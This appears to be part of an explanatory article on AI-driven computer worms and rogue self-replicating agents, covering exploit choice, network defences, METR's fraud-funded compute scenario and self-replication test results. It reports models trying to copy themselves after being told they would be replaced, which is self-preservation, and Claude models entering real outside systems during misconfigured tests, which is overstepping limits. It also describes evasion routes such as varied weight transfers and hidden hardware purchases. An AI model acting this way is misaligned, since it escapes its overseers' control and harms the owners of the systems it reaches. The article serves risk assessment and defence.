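Microsoft's March 2017 patch protected a host from EternalBlue, whichever worm was using it. A single patch does less against a worm that can choose among many flaws. If ten flaws each affect a random 10 percent of hosts, a worm that can exploit only one of them can infect 10 percent of hosts, and patching that flaw on every host reduces this to zero. A worm that can exploit all ten can infect 65 percent, and the same patch reduces that to 61 percent.

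The older botnets already used more than one way to break in. WannaMine logged in to patched machines with stolen passwords, and Smominru's operators kept adding new methods. But people had to write and test each method, while the worm in Guan's experiment worked out its attacks for each host as it spread.

An AI worm could also shorten the time owners have to react. Owners had about six weeks to install the 2017 patch before Adylkuzz began to spread, and many took years. Guan and colleagues argue that an AI worm could use a new flaw within hours of its disclosure. Their own test was slower, since it used flaws that had been public for up to about two months, and the researchers supplied the documents.

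Defences that don't depend on knowing which flaw a worm exploits would work against both AI worms and conventional ones. For example, dividing up the network would restrict an AI worm just as it would have restricted WannaMine. Every host on the mock network could reach every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case.

Defenders can also look for signs of the model's size. WannaMine's miner, password stealer and spreading code fitted inside a database that comes with Windows. Copying 119 GB takes about 16 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection and more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. Air and colleagues list large transfers and unusual GPU activity among the signs of an infection, but note that companies working with AI routinely move large models. Their agents also varied how they transferred the weights, and some downloaded a public copy from the internet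 instead.

Hosts without a GPU are another weak point because they have to keep sending queries to the hosts that run the model. Guan and colleagues stress that their worm has no single point of failure, since queries move to another GPU host if one disappears. But a defender who found and shut down all the GPU hosts would leave the other copies unable to plan an attack. In a network like theirs, the defender would have to find five, plus any outside the network that the worm was already using. Smominru's hosts similarly depended on more than 20 servers, which were hard to shut down.

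### Agents that pay for their own computers

An AI agent could buy some of its computing power instead of hacking computers to get it. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, considered this possibility in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in November 2024. In its scenario, agents that no human controls earn money online and buy computing power to run more copies of themselves. They spread the copies over many hidden sites so that the authorities can't easily shut them all down.

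METR looked for a decisive barrier that would stop a population of AI agents from making money and buying hardware to grow, and did not find one. It estimated that the agents would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5 percent of what criminals make from email fraud in which a scammer poses as a colleague or supplier. The agents would have to hide who was buying the hardware, but smugglers already get restricted chips past American export controls. METR's authors disagreed about whether such a population was likely to grow beyond 10,000 H100-equivalents.

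Air and colleagues put the rent for two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour, so renting 10,000 H100s would cost between about $220 million and $350 million a year. The fraud income METR estimates would be roughly enough to pay for them if the agents could spend most of it on computing.

The $8,500 a day that Smominru was earning in January 2018 would rent between 90 and 140 H100s at 2026 prices. Those GPUs would have about the same memory bandwidth as the botnet's hosts but could do far more arithmetic for AI, since the hosts together matched only two H100s. An agent that controlled such a botnet might do better to mine on it and rent GPUs with the proceeds than to run its own model there.

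Several partial barriers could together prevent growth, so failing to find a single decisive one does not show that growth is likely. The authorities might find it easier to block payments for computing than to stop online fraud. But many legitimate customers rent the same eight-GPU servers, so a cloud company would have trouble identifying a customer that was a front for an agent.

Size is a problem for the most capable models on this route too. Nolan writes that some may have more than 5 trillion weights. Even at half a byte per weight, one copy would take up 2.5 TB and fill the GPU memory of four eight-chip A100 or H100 servers. An agent built on such a model would also first have to get its weights out of its developer's data centre.

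The Palisade experiments tested only whether agents could replicate themselves, not whether they would try unprompted, since the prompt told them what to do. Air and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute, which had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication by the end of 2025, even though success rates in its tests had risen from 5 to 60 percent in two years. They also mention studies in which models tried to copy themselves under particular conditions, such as after being told that a new model would replace them.

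More recent work suggests that such agents would struggle to stay hidden. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents performed significantly worse on tasks that required stealth, strategic judgment or anticipating an opponent. Those skills determine how long a copy survives, and the growth condition depends as much on survival as on the success rate. A criminal operating the worm could partly make up for this weakness by handling the hiding.

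AI companies have meanwhile given self-replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy once treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version no longer lists it as one. OpenAI moved it to a research category that doesn't delay a release. Air and colleagues reported these changes and also found that success rates had risen sharply.

### Outside the laboratory

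The closest public cases to a worm carrying a language model are break-ins by AI agents that were not spreading. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that Claude models had entered real outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but the misconfigured tests were connected to the internet. The company found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth from January 2026, and then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. If a developer can overlook an intrusion by its own model for months, the lack of reports about AI worms is only moderate evidence that none exist.

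PoeLLM, the mining botnet on hijacked AI servers, comes close to being a worm that carries a language model, but nothing in the published description suggests that a model chooses its attacks.

The experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate familiar hacking techniques than about agents escaping on their own. Criminals can already do that without a worm that carries a model. The AI can write the exploit in advance, and the worm that uses it can be as small and fast as WannaCry and doesn't need GPUs on its victims' machines.

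GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* examined this kind of help. In 2025 the research organisation asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters to imagine that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The scenario doesn't require the worm to find GPUs. GovAI describes the survey as a pilot, and its assumption may not have come true.
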